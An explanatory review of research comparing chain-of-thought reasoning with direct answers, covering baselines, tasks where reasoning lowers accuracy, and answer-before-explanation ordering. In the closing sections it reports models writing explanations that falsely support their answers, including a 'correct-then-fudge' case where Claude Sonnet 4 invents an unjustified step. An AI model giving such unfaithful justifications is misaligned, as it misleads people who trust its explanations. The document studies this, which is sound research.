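Ariel and colleagues estimated how much a team would lose by using the wrong baseline if it could use chain of thought with only a third of its models. The team uses it with the models that gained most in a small trial and asks the others for only the final answer. If the trial used forced answers as the baseline, the team picks some models that would have reasoned even when asked for only the final answer. The table compares this team with one whose trial used requested answers.

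| | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average gain of the best possible third (points) | 68.9 | 56.0 | 26.5 |
| Extra loss per chosen model from using forced answers (points) | 8.8 | 13.1 | 3.0 |

The opposite mistake, choosing by requested gains and then running the models with forced answers, cost 2.4 to 3.0 points.

These losses come from having to rank models against each other. If the team instead gave chain of thought to every model that gained more than 5 points, the two baselines would lead to different decisions for only 7% to 12% of models, because most models gained much more than 5 points. The choice of baseline therefore matters less when deciding whether one particular model should use chain of thought.

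A team that already has forced gains can correct them. The correction reduced the total loss, compared with the best possible choice, from 13.2 to 0.8 points on MATH-500 and from 9.8 to 2.4 on GSM8K. Counting *w* requires no answer key, and 50 questions were enough to estimate it well on mathematics.

If the team doesn't yet know how it will run its models, it can use a split pilot:

1. Have every model answer 100 questions with chain of thought.
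2. Get requested answers to 50 of the questions and forced answers to the other 50.
3. Subtract each model's combined direct accuracy from its chain-of-thought accuracy, and choose the models with the largest differences.

The split pilot takes no more model calls than an ordinary trial. The researchers judged each trial by its loss under whichever baseline was worse for it. On GSM8K, the split pilot lost 1.83 points, compared with 2.78 for the better of the two ordinary trials. It also did better on the other three benchmarks, including HotpotQA, where the correction failed.

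The right baseline otherwise depends on the question. Requested answers suit a developer whose product will ask for short answers, provided the test uses the same wording as the product. Forced answers are better for measuring how much a model relies on writing out its steps, although the researcher should check that the opening hasn't caused formatting errors or changed the answers of models that rarely reason. Ariel and colleagues recommend that researchers comparing models across papers report how they obtained the direct answers and give each model's *w*.

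With some models, developers can get a direct answer only by asking for one. According to Anthropic's *Migrating to Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1*, developers cannot switch off either model's built-in reasoning or write the beginning of its reply.

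## Experiments on tasks where reasoning first lowers accuracy

Most controlled comparisons found that chain of thought helped or made little difference, with occasional losses such as Gemini 2.5 Flash's on GPQA Diamond. Some researchers have looked for tasks where the losses are large. Their experiments compare three different things:

- the same model with and without an instruction to reason
- the same model with built-in reasoning switched on and off
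- two models, only one of which learned to reason at length in training

Only experiments that change the instruction test a prompting strategy. Turning a model's reasoning setting on or off can also change how the software formats the conversation and how long the replies are. Experiments that compare two models have a similar problem, because the models can differ in size, training data and much else.

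### Tasks where thinking makes people worse

In 2024, Liu and colleagues chose six tasks from psychology on which people do worse when they deliberate or explain themselves. They expected models to have the same difficulty on three of the tasks, and chain of thought lowered accuracy on all three.

In one task, the model saw strings generated by hidden rules, called an artificial grammar, and had to judge whether new strings followed the same rules. People do this better when they don't try to put the pattern into words. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 87.5% with a direct answer to 64.4% with chain of thought. The largest loss in the paper, 36.3 percentage points, comes from comparing OpenAI's o1-preview with GPT-4o, so it doesn't measure the effect of chain-of-thought prompting.

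Another task was to recognize a face among five candidates. All six models did worse with chain of thought, five of them significantly. GPT-4o fell from 64.0% to 51.2%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 97.8% to 94.8%. With either prompt, two weaker models scored below the 20% expected from guessing, often because they answered that all the images showed the same person.

The remaining task gives the best clue to what went wrong. The model had to sort ten vehicles into two categories, with feedback after each guess, and repeat the list until it got all ten right or had made 15 passes. One feature predicted the category 80% of the time. Each vehicle also had a unique color, which the model could use to look up the right answer from an earlier pass.

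| Model | Average passes, direct answer | Average passes, chain of thought |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 2.9 | 12.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.3 | 6.4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 2.4 | 5.5 |

With direct answers, GPT-4o consistently got all ten right by the second or third pass. With chain of thought, it stayed at about eight, the score that the 80% rule would give. It probably kept reasoning from the rule even though the correct answers were already in the prompt.

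Liu and colleagues thought that the reasons people fail at the other three tasks wouldn't apply to models. Chain of thought had mixed results on these tasks. One task was to spot contradictions, which people do worse after trying to explain how both statements could be true. On one set of statements, chain of thought raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 53.2% to 93.9% but lowered Gemini 1.5 Pro's from 73.2% to 68.2%. It didn't significantly affect how accurately models judged water levels in tilted cups. It mostly helped them choose the best of four apartments, a task where people struggle to remember all the features but a model can reread them.

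### Errors that accumulate over steps

Each written step is another chance to make a mistake. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, measured this on puzzles that require an exact series of swaps. They estimated that GPT-4o's error rate starts at about 2% per step and grows by 0.1 percentage points with each further step. The chance of completing *m* steps without a mistake is then at most about:

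exp(−0.02*m* − 0.0005*m*(*m* + 1))

This gives 77% for 10 steps and 34% for 30, close to GPT-4o's measured accuracy of 78% and 34%. The figures match partly because Guo and colleagues fitted the error rates to the same results.

Their experiment had no direct-answer condition, so it shows that long reasoning becomes unreliable, but not that answering directly would be better. A direct answer to a 30-step puzzle would probably be worse, as in the game with five cups. Accumulated errors can make reasoning the worse strategy only when the model has a good chance of getting the answer without the steps.

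Ikramullah, Majeed and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Collapses*, appear to have found such a case. In this short student paper at the AAAI conference, they tested five models on logic problems from ProofWriter. One prompt asked only for the final label, and the other allowed intermediate steps. Depth is the number of inferences needed to reach the answer. GPT-5's accuracy was:

| Depth | Direct prompt | Reasoning prompt |
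| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 60% | 20% |
| 3 | 80% | 10% |
| 4 | 90% | 0% |
| 5 | 80% | 0% |

The abstract says that reasoning fell below the direct baseline after depth two, but the table already shows a 40-point loss at depth two.

The test had only 100 questions, about 20 at each depth. If GPT-5 got 18 of 20 right, the 95% interval for its accuracy runs from about 70% to 97%. A difference of 90 points is too large to be due to chance, but the 0% scores are suspicious. If the possible answers are "true", "false" and "unknown", random guessing would get about a third of the questions right, and would get all 20 wrong only about once in 3,000 attempts. The scoring program may have failed to find the answers in longer replies. Two of the other models, DeepSeek-32B and GLM-4.5-Air, scored 0% at depths 2 to 5 with both prompts, which also suggests a scoring problem.

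Accumulated errors are an unlikely explanation. Even at the error rate Guo and colleagues estimated for GPT-4o on their puzzles, a model would get four steps right about 91% of the time. Ikramullah and colleagues also don't report GPT-5's reasoning setting, so its "direct" answers may have followed hidden reasoning. The result is weak evidence that telling GPT-5 to reason makes it worse at logic.

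### Answer options and token limits

Theory of mind is the ability to work out what other people believe, want or feel. In *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question*, Gong, Li and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on three sets of theory-of-mind questions. HiToM uses stories in which characters move an object and leave the room. Its hardest questions nest four beliefs, such as "Where does Ann think Ben thinks Cara thinks Dan thinks the object is?" ToMATO uses conversations, and ToMBench covers a wider range of mental states.

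Each cell gives accuracy without and then with built-in reasoning.

| Models | What differs | HiToM | ToMATO | ToMBench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B | Switch | 55.8%, 48.1% | 70.5%, 64.8% | 67.4%, 72.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | Switch | 58.6%, 68.0% | 73.2%, 71.4% | 75.4%, 77.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | Model | 69.4%, 54.9% | 78.2%, 74.9% | 76.3%, 80.1% |
| GPT-4o and o3 | Model | 60.7%, 74.7% | 82.2%, 81.7% | 79.7%, 81.8% |

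Built-in reasoning lowered scores on ToMATO, raised them on ToMBench and had mixed effects on HiToM. None of these comparisons tested the effect of prompting a model to reason. When Gong and colleagues told models without built-in reasoning to think step by step on HiToM, accuracy rose from 66.5% to 72.3% for DeepSeek-V3 and from 52.5% to 64.7% for Qwen3-32B with its built-in reasoning turned off.

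The researchers think models with built-in reasoning did badly on HiToM partly because they tried to justify one of the answer options instead of working out the answer. A HiToM question can have 15 options. Removing them raised DeepSeek-R1's accuracy from 54.9% to 69.1%, and Qwen3-8B's with reasoning on from 48.1% to 62.9%. With reasoning off, removing the options lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 55.7% to 51.0%. The reasoning the researchers read also fits this explanation, because models jumped between options when they had them and followed the story in order when they didn't.

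Running out of tokens could also explain much of this. Gong and colleagues limited replies to 2,048 tokens where they could, which is roughly 8,000 to 10,000 characters of English. DeepSeek-R1's wrong answers on HiToM cluster at that length, so many of these replies may have stopped before reaching an answer. When the researchers cut off Qwen3-8B's reasoning at 1,500 tokens and made it answer, its accuracy rose to 70.6%, well above its score with reasoning off or unrestricted. They attribute the gain to less overthinking, but the cutoff also ensured that the model had tokens left to answer. Removing the options may have helped partly by shortening the reasoning.

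OpenAI's o3 scored 83.8% on HiToM at its lowest reasoning effort but 69.3% at its highest. The token limit could also have contributed to this drop, if it applied to o3's hidden reasoning. A count of unfinished replies would help separate the effect of the limit from the effect of more reasoning.

#### Small models writing code

Ghoshal, Basak and colleagues (2026) did count them in *Think Less, Code Better*. They gave models the 164 Python problems in HumanEval, with or without the line "Think step by step before implementing". The table shows the share of problems that Qwen2.5-Coder models solved. Base models have been trained only to continue text, while instruction-tuned models have also been trained to follow requests.

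| Model size | Tuned, direct | Tuned, step by step | Base, direct | Base, step by step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5B | 64.6% | 49.4% | 9.8% | 23.2% |
| 7B | 84.1% | 83.5% | 17.7% | 34.1% |
| 14B | 84.1% | 86.6% | 15.9% | 44.5% |

This comparison directly tests the instruction. The smallest tuned model lost 15.2 points of accuracy. Its replies grew from 227 to 339 tokens on average, and the share cut off by the 512-token limit rose from 1.2% to 9.1%. Every cut-off reply failed. Ghoshal and colleagues estimate that these cutoffs account for about a third of the loss.

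The model also wrote worse code in replies that had enough room to finish, where the success rate fell from 66.7% to 52.3%. The wording of the added line may matter. On a test set of half the problems, the same model solved 47.6% with no added line, 34.1% with "Think step by step before implementing" and 48.8% with "Plan your solution before coding". Asking the model to prepare therefore doesn't always lower its accuracy, although the test set had only 82 problems.

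The model size at which the loss disappears also varies. In *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026), chain of thought lowered a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's HumanEval score from 74.4% to 45.7% but raised the other two models' scores by 9.1 and 23.2 points.

### Format errors and near-perfect scores

After a long explanation, a model may give its answer in the wrong form or not give one at all. In the apartment task, Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy on the closest choices fell from 42% to 6% with chain of thought, and Liu and colleagues found that it often failed to return an answer after reasoning. Better scoring can make an apparent loss disappear. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* tested whether chain of thought lowers accuracy on MMLU and ARC-Challenge, and found that with correctly extracted answers it either left accuracy unchanged or raised it by up to 4.6 points.

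In *SyntaxBench*, Larni, Nahed and colleagues (2026) found a loss of accuracy that format errors can't explain. They asked Qwen3.6-27B whether each of 800 strings was a palindrome (the same forwards and backwards), with the model's built-in reasoning switched on or off.

| Solved examples in the prompt | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 91.9% | 95.5% |
| 1 | 89.9% | 81.9% |
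| 4 | 95.2% | 88.6% |

With four examples in the prompt, turning reasoning on made about 55 right answers wrong and about two wrong answers right. The scoring program could read every answer, so this result doesn't fit well with the suggestion by Larni and colleagues that reasoning disturbs the output format. Reasoning helped when the prompt had no examples, so the loss seems to come from combining reasoning with examples. On the four easiest character tasks, including this one, Gemma 4 31B did almost equally well with reasoning on or off.

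Scores near 100% leave much more room for losses than for gains. Suppose a model gets 95 of 100 questions right, and reasoning replaces a random tenth of its answers with ones that have a 50% chance of being right. On average, this would spoil 4.75 right answers and fix 0.25 wrong ones, lowering accuracy by 4.5 points. If the model had started at 50%, the same process would not change its accuracy on average.

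Nearly all of the accuracy lost on the palindrome task came from rejecting real palindromes, so the loss isn't random. With four examples, accuracy on palindromes fell from 90.75% to 77.25%, while accuracy on other strings stayed at almost 100%. This result covers only one model, on a task it could already do well.

*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) compares chain of thought with direct answering in five small models on four tasks. Chain of thought lowered accuracy in 6 of the 20 comparisons, but only one loss was larger than 1.5 points. In that case, Qwen 2.5 1.5B fell from 77.6% to 67.2% at spotting anachronisms, while the 7B version rose from 75.2% to 87.0%. Four of the five smaller losses were on a social task where direct answering was already between 85% and 90% accurate.

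### Abandoning a right answer

A model can also start with the right idea and then reason its way to a wrong answer. *When Chain-of-Thought Backfires* (2026) tested MedGemma, a model trained on medical text, on 4,183 questions. Chain of thought changed 750 right answers to wrong ones and corrected 512 wrong answers, lowering accuracy by 5.7 points. In one case about organophosphate poisoning, the model identified the condition and the antidote, atropine, but then continued reasoning and chose neostigmine, which would make the patient worse.

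That example shows the mechanism directly, but some of the 750 spoiled answers may have gone wrong from the start of the reasoning. The paper classes only 25.6% of the cases it analyzed as self-contradictory. *BrainBench* (2026) offers a similar explanation for mixed results with extended thinking on common-sense questions. Extra reasoning helped when a question required looking past a literal reading, but hurt on some physics and wording tricks where the first answer was sometimes right.

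Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026), in *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, found that models trained to reason scored 54.1% on LogiQA2, a set of logical reasoning questions, compared with 58.4% for ordinary instruction-tuned models. A judge model marked 34.2% of the ordinary models' replies as skipping necessary steps, compared with 20.3% of the reasoning models' replies. Nyandwi and colleagues conclude that the task rewards quickly recognizing the form of an argument.

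This doesn't show that direct answers are better. The two groups contain different models, all with 3 to 9 billion parameters. The ordinary models may also have reasoned in writing, because the researchers used chain-of-thought prompts wherever a benchmark supplied them. Models trained to reason did better on four of the study's six benchmarks.

A smaller experiment in the same paper is more informative about how reasoning goes wrong. Nyandwi and colleagues gave Qwen3-4B-Thinking an extra instruction, either to express doubt at every step or to match its confidence to the strength of its reasoning, use the right subject knowledge, and notice missing information.

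| Benchmark | Doubt every step | No extra instruction | Match confidence to reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MATH-500 | 80.2% | 84.8% | 90.6% |
| MMLU-Pro mathematics | 46.3% | 58.4% | 62.0% |
| GPQA | 45.6% | 49.1% | 49.8% |

The differences on GPQA could be due to chance, but those on the two mathematics sets were statistically significant. The model reasoned in all three conditions, so constant doubt can lower accuracy even on mathematics, where reasoning usually helps most. The prompts changed several habits at once, so the experiment can't show how much of the effect came from doubt alone.

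### Predicting a loss

Reasoning rarely lowers accuracy by much unless the model does well when answering directly, since the accuracy of a model that is already guessing can't fall much further. But good direct accuracy isn't enough to predict a large drop, because models that answer well directly often do just as well or better with reasoning.

Liu and colleagues' psychological approach is the best-tested way of predicting which tasks will lose accuracy when a model reasons first. They compared 50 of their results with 378 comparisons from Sprague and colleagues, and report that their own tasks produced significantly more losses, and larger ones. If there were no real difference, the chance of getting at least as many losses would be about 1 in 9,000. This shows that psychology is a good place to look for such tasks, but the 50 results come from just six tasks, with several models tested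 on each, so they are weak evidence of how often a prediction would be right on a new task.

When Liu and colleagues considered only whether humans had difficulty, they correctly predicted losses in accuracy on three of the six tasks. Their predictions improved when they also asked whether models would share the cause of that difficulty, such as following a simple rule despite exceptions. Answering that question takes judgment, and they acknowledge that different versions of the other three tasks might also have produced losses.

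Small model size predicts a loss of accuracy less consistently. The step-by-step instruction hurt the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen coding model, but not a DeepSeek model of similar size, whose replies barely changed in length. The clearest losses from an instruction appear in small models and in leading models of 2024, such as GPT-4o. The evidence of losses in newer large models is much weaker, because the main example, GPT-5's result on ProofWriter, is doubtful.

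## Experiments that move the explanation before or after the answer

Comparing chain of thought with a direct answer changes both whether the reply contains an explanation and whether the answer comes after one. Order experiments include an explanation in both replies and change only whether it comes before or after the answer. On tasks that require calculation, a model can lose most of its accuracy when it answers first. On tasks that involve reading a passage or looking at an image, the effect is usually smaller, and answering first often improves accuracy.

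### The first comparisons, in 2022

Ye and Durrett wrote few-shot prompts in which the solved examples had an explanation before the answer, an explanation after it, or no explanation. They used three tasks:

- **Synth:** questions about short invented passages, each of which requires combining two sentences.
- **AdvHotpot:** HotpotQA questions with misleading paragraphs added.
- **E-SNLI:** deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

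The table gives accuracy in percent. The last model, text-davinci-002, was OpenAI's successor to the version of InstructGPT they tested.

| Model | Explanation | Synth | AdvHotpot | E-SNLI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OPT | None | 40.5 | 49.7 | 44.0 |
| | Before the answer | 29.6 | 52.6 | 39.3 |
| | After the answer | 40.2 | 43.3 | 43.4 |
| GPT-3 | None | 49.5 | 49.1 | 43.3 |
| | Before the answer | 47.1 | 54.1 | 40.4 |
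| | After the answer | 51.3 | 48.7 | 48.7 |
| InstructGPT | None | 54.8 | 53.2 | 56.8 |
| | Before the answer | 58.5 | 58.2 | 41.8 |
| | After the answer | 53.6 | 51.5 | 59.4 |
| text-davinci-002 | None | 72.0 | 77.7 | 69.1 |
| | Before the answer | 86.9 | 82.4 | 75.6 |
| | After the answer | 81.1 | 77.2 | 69.4 |

Models scored higher when they explained before answering in 7 of the 12 comparisons. Every model did better this way on AdvHotpot, and text-davinci-002 gained 5 to 6 points on all three tasks. On E-SNLI, the other three models did better when they answered first, with InstructGPT gaining 17.6 points. Many of the smaller differences could be due to chance, because each test had only 250 questions and the scores varied with the choice of solved examples.

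On Synth, text-davinci-002 scored 72.0% with no explanations and 81.1% when it answered first and explained afterwards. Since the model wrote its own explanation after the answer, the explanations in the solved examples must have helped it answer.

### Explaining the problem before solving it

An explanation can also be about the question instead of the solution. In *Question-Analysis Prompting Improves LLM Performance in Reasoning Tasks*, Yugeswardeenoo, Zhu and O'Brien (2024) told the model to explain the problem in at least a set number of words and then solve it. The restatement and the working both come before the answer, so this tests the value of the restatement and not the effect of order.

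The table gives GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy in percent. AQuA is a set of multiple-choice algebra problems.

| Instruction | GSM8K | AQuA | SAT mathematics | StrategyQA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 78.7 | 52.8 | 70.9 | 65.1 |
| Explain in at least 25 words | 67.1 | 39.4 | 35.0 | 63.1 |
| Explain in at least 100 words | 77.4 | 53.9 | 75.0 | 57.1 |
| Explain in at least 150 words | 78.5 | 59.4 | 78.6 | 53.2 |
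| Explain in at least 200 words | 76.8 | 52.4 | 75.0 | 51.8 |

Explaining the problem in 150 words raised accuracy on the algebra and SAT problems by 7 to 8 points but lowered it by 12 on StrategyQA's yes-or-no questions. Accuracy collapsed at 25 words partly because many replies were unfinished, including 51% of those to the SAT problems. The best length is also harder to pick before seeing the scores. With GPT-4 Turbo, which already solved about 95% of the GSM8K and SAT problems, no version changed accuracy by more than about 3 points.

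The length requirement was necessary. When Yugeswardeenoo and colleagues asked only for an explanation followed by a solution, the model usually skipped the explanation and started solving.

### Field order in structured output

Developers often have a model reply in JSON, a format made up of named fields, so that another program can read the reply. If the answer field comes before the explanation field, a model that writes from left to right has to answer before it explains, even if the developer didn't intend that order.

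In *Evaluating Explanation-Driven Vision-Language Reasoning via Generation Order Interventions*, Liang, Rippe and colleagues (2026) tested this by swapping the two fields without changing the rest of the prompt. They used Qwen2.5-VL and LLaVA-1.5, two models that accept images and have about 7 billion parameters each. One task was to answer questions about photographs, and another was an image version of E-SNLI, where the model judges whether a picture supports a statement, contradicts it or does neither. The first two rows give accuracy, and the others give F1, a score out of 100 that falls with both missed cases and false alarms.

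| Task | Qwen, explanation first | Qwen, answer first | LLaVA, explanation first | LLaVA, answer first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Photograph questions, easy (1,075) | 86.2 | 87.8 | 76.7 | 76.0 |
| Photograph questions, hard (70) | 80.0 | 75.7 | 65.7 | 75.7 |
| Picture supports statement | 81.3 | 81.7 | 63.3 | 67.2 |
| Picture does neither | 55.1 | 54.1 | 14.2 | 11.4 |
| Picture contradicts statement | 79.2 | 52.1 | 62.4 | 75.6 |

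Field order made little difference on the easy questions. On the hard ones, Qwen's 4-point difference amounts to only three questions. The large effects were on contradictions, where Qwen did 27 points better explaining first and LLaVA did 13 points better answering first.

Order can also change which option a model favors while barely changing its average accuracy. In a third task, the model had to pick which of two images matched a caption. When the first image was right, Qwen chose it 71.5% of the time with the explanation first and 42.5% with the answer first. When the second image was right, the figures were 55.5% and 82.5%. Average accuracy was about the same, 63.5% and 62.5%, but answering first made the model favor the second image. A test set in which the first image was usually right would have made explaining first appear much more accurate.

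Some of the explanation-first scores may be too low. When it explained first, Qwen more often wrapped the JSON in extra formatting, rejected all the options or wrote its own caption, and a simple scoring program couldn't read those replies. Training both models on solved examples in both orders removed most of these errors. After this training, answering first scored 1 to 5 points higher than explaining first on the image version of E-SNLI, for both models and all three labels.

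Liang and colleagues also treat agreement between the two orders as a sign that explanations reflect the model's reasoning. This is doubtful, because a model that relies on its written explanation should sometimes change its answer when the explanation comes after it. Agreement can also be high because a model favors one option regardless of the caption. LLaVA nearly always picked the first image, so on captions that matched the second image, it gave the same answer in both orders 98.7% of the time but was right on only 0.8% of them.

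Field order should matter in the same way when a model grades other models' replies. If the score field comes before the comments field, the comments can't affect the score.

### Models that can fill in the answer last

The effect is much larger when the answer requires calculation. Yu and colleagues wrote 1,000 problems in which the model must find a few numbers in a passage of about 1,000 tokens, given in sentences such as "The secret key X is 7", and use them to calculate the result of a formula. One prompt asked for labeled sections giving the numbers, the reasoning and then the answer. The other asked for the same sections in reverse order.

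One experiment compared Qwen2.5 7B, which writes from left to right, with LLaDA, a masked diffusion model of similar size that can fill in a reply in any order. The experiment also included LLaDA with a rule that made it fill in its reply from left to right.

| Model | Reasoning first | Answer first | Loss (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 91.8% | 29.4% | 62.4 |
| LLaDA, any order | 69.0% | 57.3% | 11.7 |
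| LLaDA, left to right | 64.0% | 47.2% | 16.8 |

Qwen lost more than two-thirds of its accuracy when the answer came before the reasoning. LLaDA lost much less, and its behavior suggests this is because it could fill in reasoning before settling a hard answer. It filled in each reply over 256 steps, keeping the tokens it was most confident about at each step. It settled the answer at about step 10 for simple sums such as X + Y + Z, but only at about step 203 for the hardest formula, (X − Y × Z) × W, after filling in much of the reasoning. Under the left-to-right rule, it always settled the answer within about the first 14 steps.

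The last row of the table weakens the evidence that writing order causes the loss. Making LLaDA write from left to right increased its loss by only 5 points, a small part of the 51-point difference between LLaDA and Qwen. Even under this rule, LLaDA differs from an ordinary model because it still makes a prediction for every position at each step. Qwen also started from a much higher score, so it had more points to lose.

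Training also seems to matter. Dream, a diffusion model built from the parameters of a left-to-right model, lost about 46% of its GSM8K accuracy in relative terms when it answered first, compared with about 67% for Qwen and less than 5% for LLaDA. Delaying the answer doesn't help when the model can't do the calculation. LLaDA solved only 1 of the 109 problems with the hardest formula when asked to answer first.

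On these problems, LLaDA was the better choice when the format required the answer first, but Qwen was far more accurate when the reasoning could come first.

### Driving decisions

Putting the answer first can also help. Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?*, trained models at the carmaker Li Auto to choose which way to drive from camera images taken in underground car parks. They tested the models on about 5,000 examples.

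| Order in training | Order in the test | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Decision only | Decision only | 73.49 |
| Reasoning first | Reasoning first | 72.14 |
| Decision first | Decision first | 74.50 |
| Half of each | Reasoning first | 71.71 |
| Half of each | Decision first | 74.04 |

The last two rows are the best test of order because they come from the same trained model, while the other rows also differ in training. In those last two rows, deciding before explaining scored 2.3 points higher.

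Some of the loss came from irrelevant details in the original reasoning, such as parked cars and zone labels. When Lin and colleagues trained a model on shorter reasoning without these details, the reasoning-first score rose from 72.14 to 73.85, slightly above the score of the model that gave only a decision. Reasoning also helped a weak base model with no specialized driving training, raising its F1 from 63.73 to 68.89.

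The reasoning-first model followed its written reasoning even when that reasoning was wrong. Replacing the reasoning with a fixed text that concluded "turn right" cut F1 from 72.14 to 11.84. Reversing only the directions in the model's own reasoning, so that "left" became "right", cut F1 to 16.80. Lin and colleagues see the second result as evidence that the model follows the argument and doesn't just copy words. But they also reversed the decision stated at the end of the reasoning, so a model that only copied that decision would produce the same result.

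In another test, on two general-purpose video models, they changed only the order requested in the prompt. Both models scored higher on all three sets of video questions when they answered first, by 1.1 to 4.1 points. A robot arm succeeded in 69.2% of trials when the decision came first and 67.1% when the reasoning came first, a difference of about 19 trials in 900.

If the model states its decision first, the car can act without waiting for the reasoning. The decision took 3 tokens and the reasoning averaged 130, so the car can act about 44 times sooner.

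Surprisingly, the decision-first model in the table scored 1 point higher than the decision-only model, even though neither can use an explanation when it decides. The decision-first model had also learned to write explanations, which seems to have improved its decisions.

### Answering first and justifying afterwards

Sin and colleagues found a similar effect from prompting alone. They compared two instructions:

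- **Direct:** "State the final answer immediately."
- **Justify:** "State the final answer immediately and justify your answer."

The study tested 13 models on 9 benchmarks with built-in reasoning turned off. Every prompt included three solved examples. Asking for a justification raised accuracy in 99 of the 117 model-benchmark combinations (84.62%), lowered it in 16, and made no difference in 2.

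#### How large the gains are

Sin and colleagues report an average relative improvement of 15.57%, but the average gain is about 2.1 percentage points and the median gain is about 1.4. The relative figure is large because many starting scores are very low. For example, a small Llama model's score on one set of Harvard-MIT tournament problems doubled from 1.44% to 2.88%, which would be 12 right answers instead of 6 on a set of 416 problems.

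A few combinations gained much more. On GPQA, two Qwen3.5 models improved by 12.8 and 15.1 points. On GSM8K, where chain of thought helps a great deal, the ten open models gained only 0.1 points on average, and four of them did slightly worse.

#### The instruction and the reasoning text

A chain-of-thought prompt could help because of the instruction, because of the reasoning that the model writes, or both. Let *A*(*d*) be a model's accuracy when it answers immediately under instruction *d*, and *A*(*d*, *c*) its accuracy when it writes reasoning *c* first. With *d*₀ for the direct instruction and *d*ₛ for "think step by step", the gain is the sum of two parts:

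*A*(*d*ₛ, *c*) − *A*(*d*₀) = [*A*(*d*ₛ) − *A*(*d*₀)] + [*A*(*d*ₛ, *c*) − *A*(*d*ₛ)]

The first bracket is the effect of the instruction alone, and the second is the effect of the reasoning text. Sin and colleagues measured something like the first bracket, but with "justify your answer" in place of "think step by step". Their result shows that an instruction can improve an answer without any reasoning before it, but not how much of the usual gain from chain of thought comes from the instruction. A researcher could measure that by telling a model to think step by step and then forcing a direct answer.

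The split works only if the models wrote no reasoning before the answer. Sin and colleagues checked this for the ten open models. On every benchmark, at least 99.6% of replies gave the answer before the justification and in a form the scoring program could read. The median number of tokens up to the end of the answer was 10.5 with the direct instruction and 10.9 with the request to justify, both below the 16 tokens that Ariel and colleagues allowed for forced answers. The check doesn't cover the three commercial models, which account for 27 of the 117 combinations.

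The scores are also consistent with this. Llama 3.3 70B scored 35.8% on GSM8K when it answered first and justified afterwards. That is close to the slightly older Llama 3.1 70B's score with forced answers in Ariel and colleagues' experiment, and far below its score with chain of thought.

#### Why a later justification might help

Sin and colleagues suggest that a model prepares for later tokens while it writes earlier ones, so having to justify an answer changes how the model computes it. They didn't test this directly, but they asked three models to write other kinds of text after the answer. The table gives average accuracy in percent, and the first row averages the same models' direct scores.

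| Requested after the answer | GPQA | MMLU-Pro | GSM8K |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 33.7 | 41.6 | 20.8 |
| A summary | 32.6 | 43.5 | 20.2 |
| Confidence, with a brief explanation | 34.5 | 44.4 | 21.1 |
| A justification | 35.9 | 45.3 | 21.8 |

Asking for a justification worked best on all three benchmarks, so the kind of text matters. On MMLU-Pro, however, asking for a summary produced about half the gain even though a summary adds no reasons for the answer, so part of the improvement there may come from asking for any text after the answer. The differences on GSM8K are about a point or less.

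Training can strengthen the effect. Sin and colleagues gave models about 3,500 mathematics problems with their correct answers and trained them only on the justifications that followed. Although the training never directly rewarded a right answer, accuracy rose by a further 0.8 points on average over the prompt alone, with nearly all of the gain on mathematics and GPQA.

#### Compared with reasoning first

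Sin and colleagues didn't compare their method with chain of thought. They did run the same prompts with built-in reasoning turned on, at low effort for the commercial models, which gives a rough idea of the difference. For Claude Haiku 4.5, accuracy in percent was:

| Benchmark | Reasoning off, direct | Reasoning off, justify | Reasoning on, direct | Reasoning on, justify |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
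| GSM8K | 48.9 | 49.9 | 95.0 | 97.7 |
| AMC 12 (school competition) | 19.6 | 24.0 | 57.9 | 67.2 |
| GPQA | 38.2 | 43.6 | 57.5 | 58.9 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 60.9 | 70.6 | 85.4 | 93.8 |

Asking for a justification after the answer closed only 2% of the accuracy gap with built-in reasoning on GSM8K, but 28% on GPQA and 40% on BIG-Bench Hard. It adds almost no computation, because a developer can stop the reply as soon as the answer is complete. It makes the most sense when a product needs a fast, direct answer anyway, but letting the model reason first is much better when accuracy on calculations matters.

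With built-in reasoning on, the request to justify helped the three commercial models on every benchmark, by an average of 4.3 points. These results, in the last column, are harder to interpret because telling a model to answer immediately can also shorten its hidden reasoning. A small Qwen3 model left its reasoning empty on 78% of one set of competition problems when told only to state its answer, and scored 23.5%. When told to justify the answer as well, it scored 91.8%. In that case, the request probably helped by making the model reason before it answered.

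### What happens to an explanation written after the answer

When a model answers before explaining, its explanation can support the answer or contradict it. For example, a passage might say that Mary hangs out with Danielle, a student, and that James hangs out with Thomas, a plumber. A model asked who hangs out with a student might wrongly answer "James". Its explanation could then report the passage correctly and contradict the answer, or support the answer by falsely claiming that Thomas is a student.

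On Synth, which uses passages of this kind, Ye and Durrett measured how often InstructGPT's explanation supported its answer and how often it was true to the passage:

| Position of the explanation | Supports the answer | True to the passage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before the answer | 64.8% | 72.8% |
| After the answer | 95.2% | 51.6% |

Explanations written after the answer agreed with it more often but were true less often. The other three models showed the same pattern on Synth. A reader who trusts an explanation because it agrees with the answer would be misled more often when the answer comes first. On AdvHotpot, however, InstructGPT's explanations supported its answer less often when they came after it (82.0% of the time) than when they came before it (91.2%).

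A model can also work out the right answer in its explanation and then add an unjustified step to reach the wrong one. Ikram, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Many Paths to the Same Mistake*, call this "correct-then-fudge". In one of their problems, Julia buys a package of spoons, her husband gives her 5 more, she uses 3, and 12 are left. The package held 10 spoons, but Claude Sonnet 4 had to explain a student's answer of 4. It set up the equation correctly and found that *x* = 10. It then wrote that the package size was 10 − 6 = 4 because Julia had used 3 of her original spoons, although nothing in the problem justifies subtracting 6.

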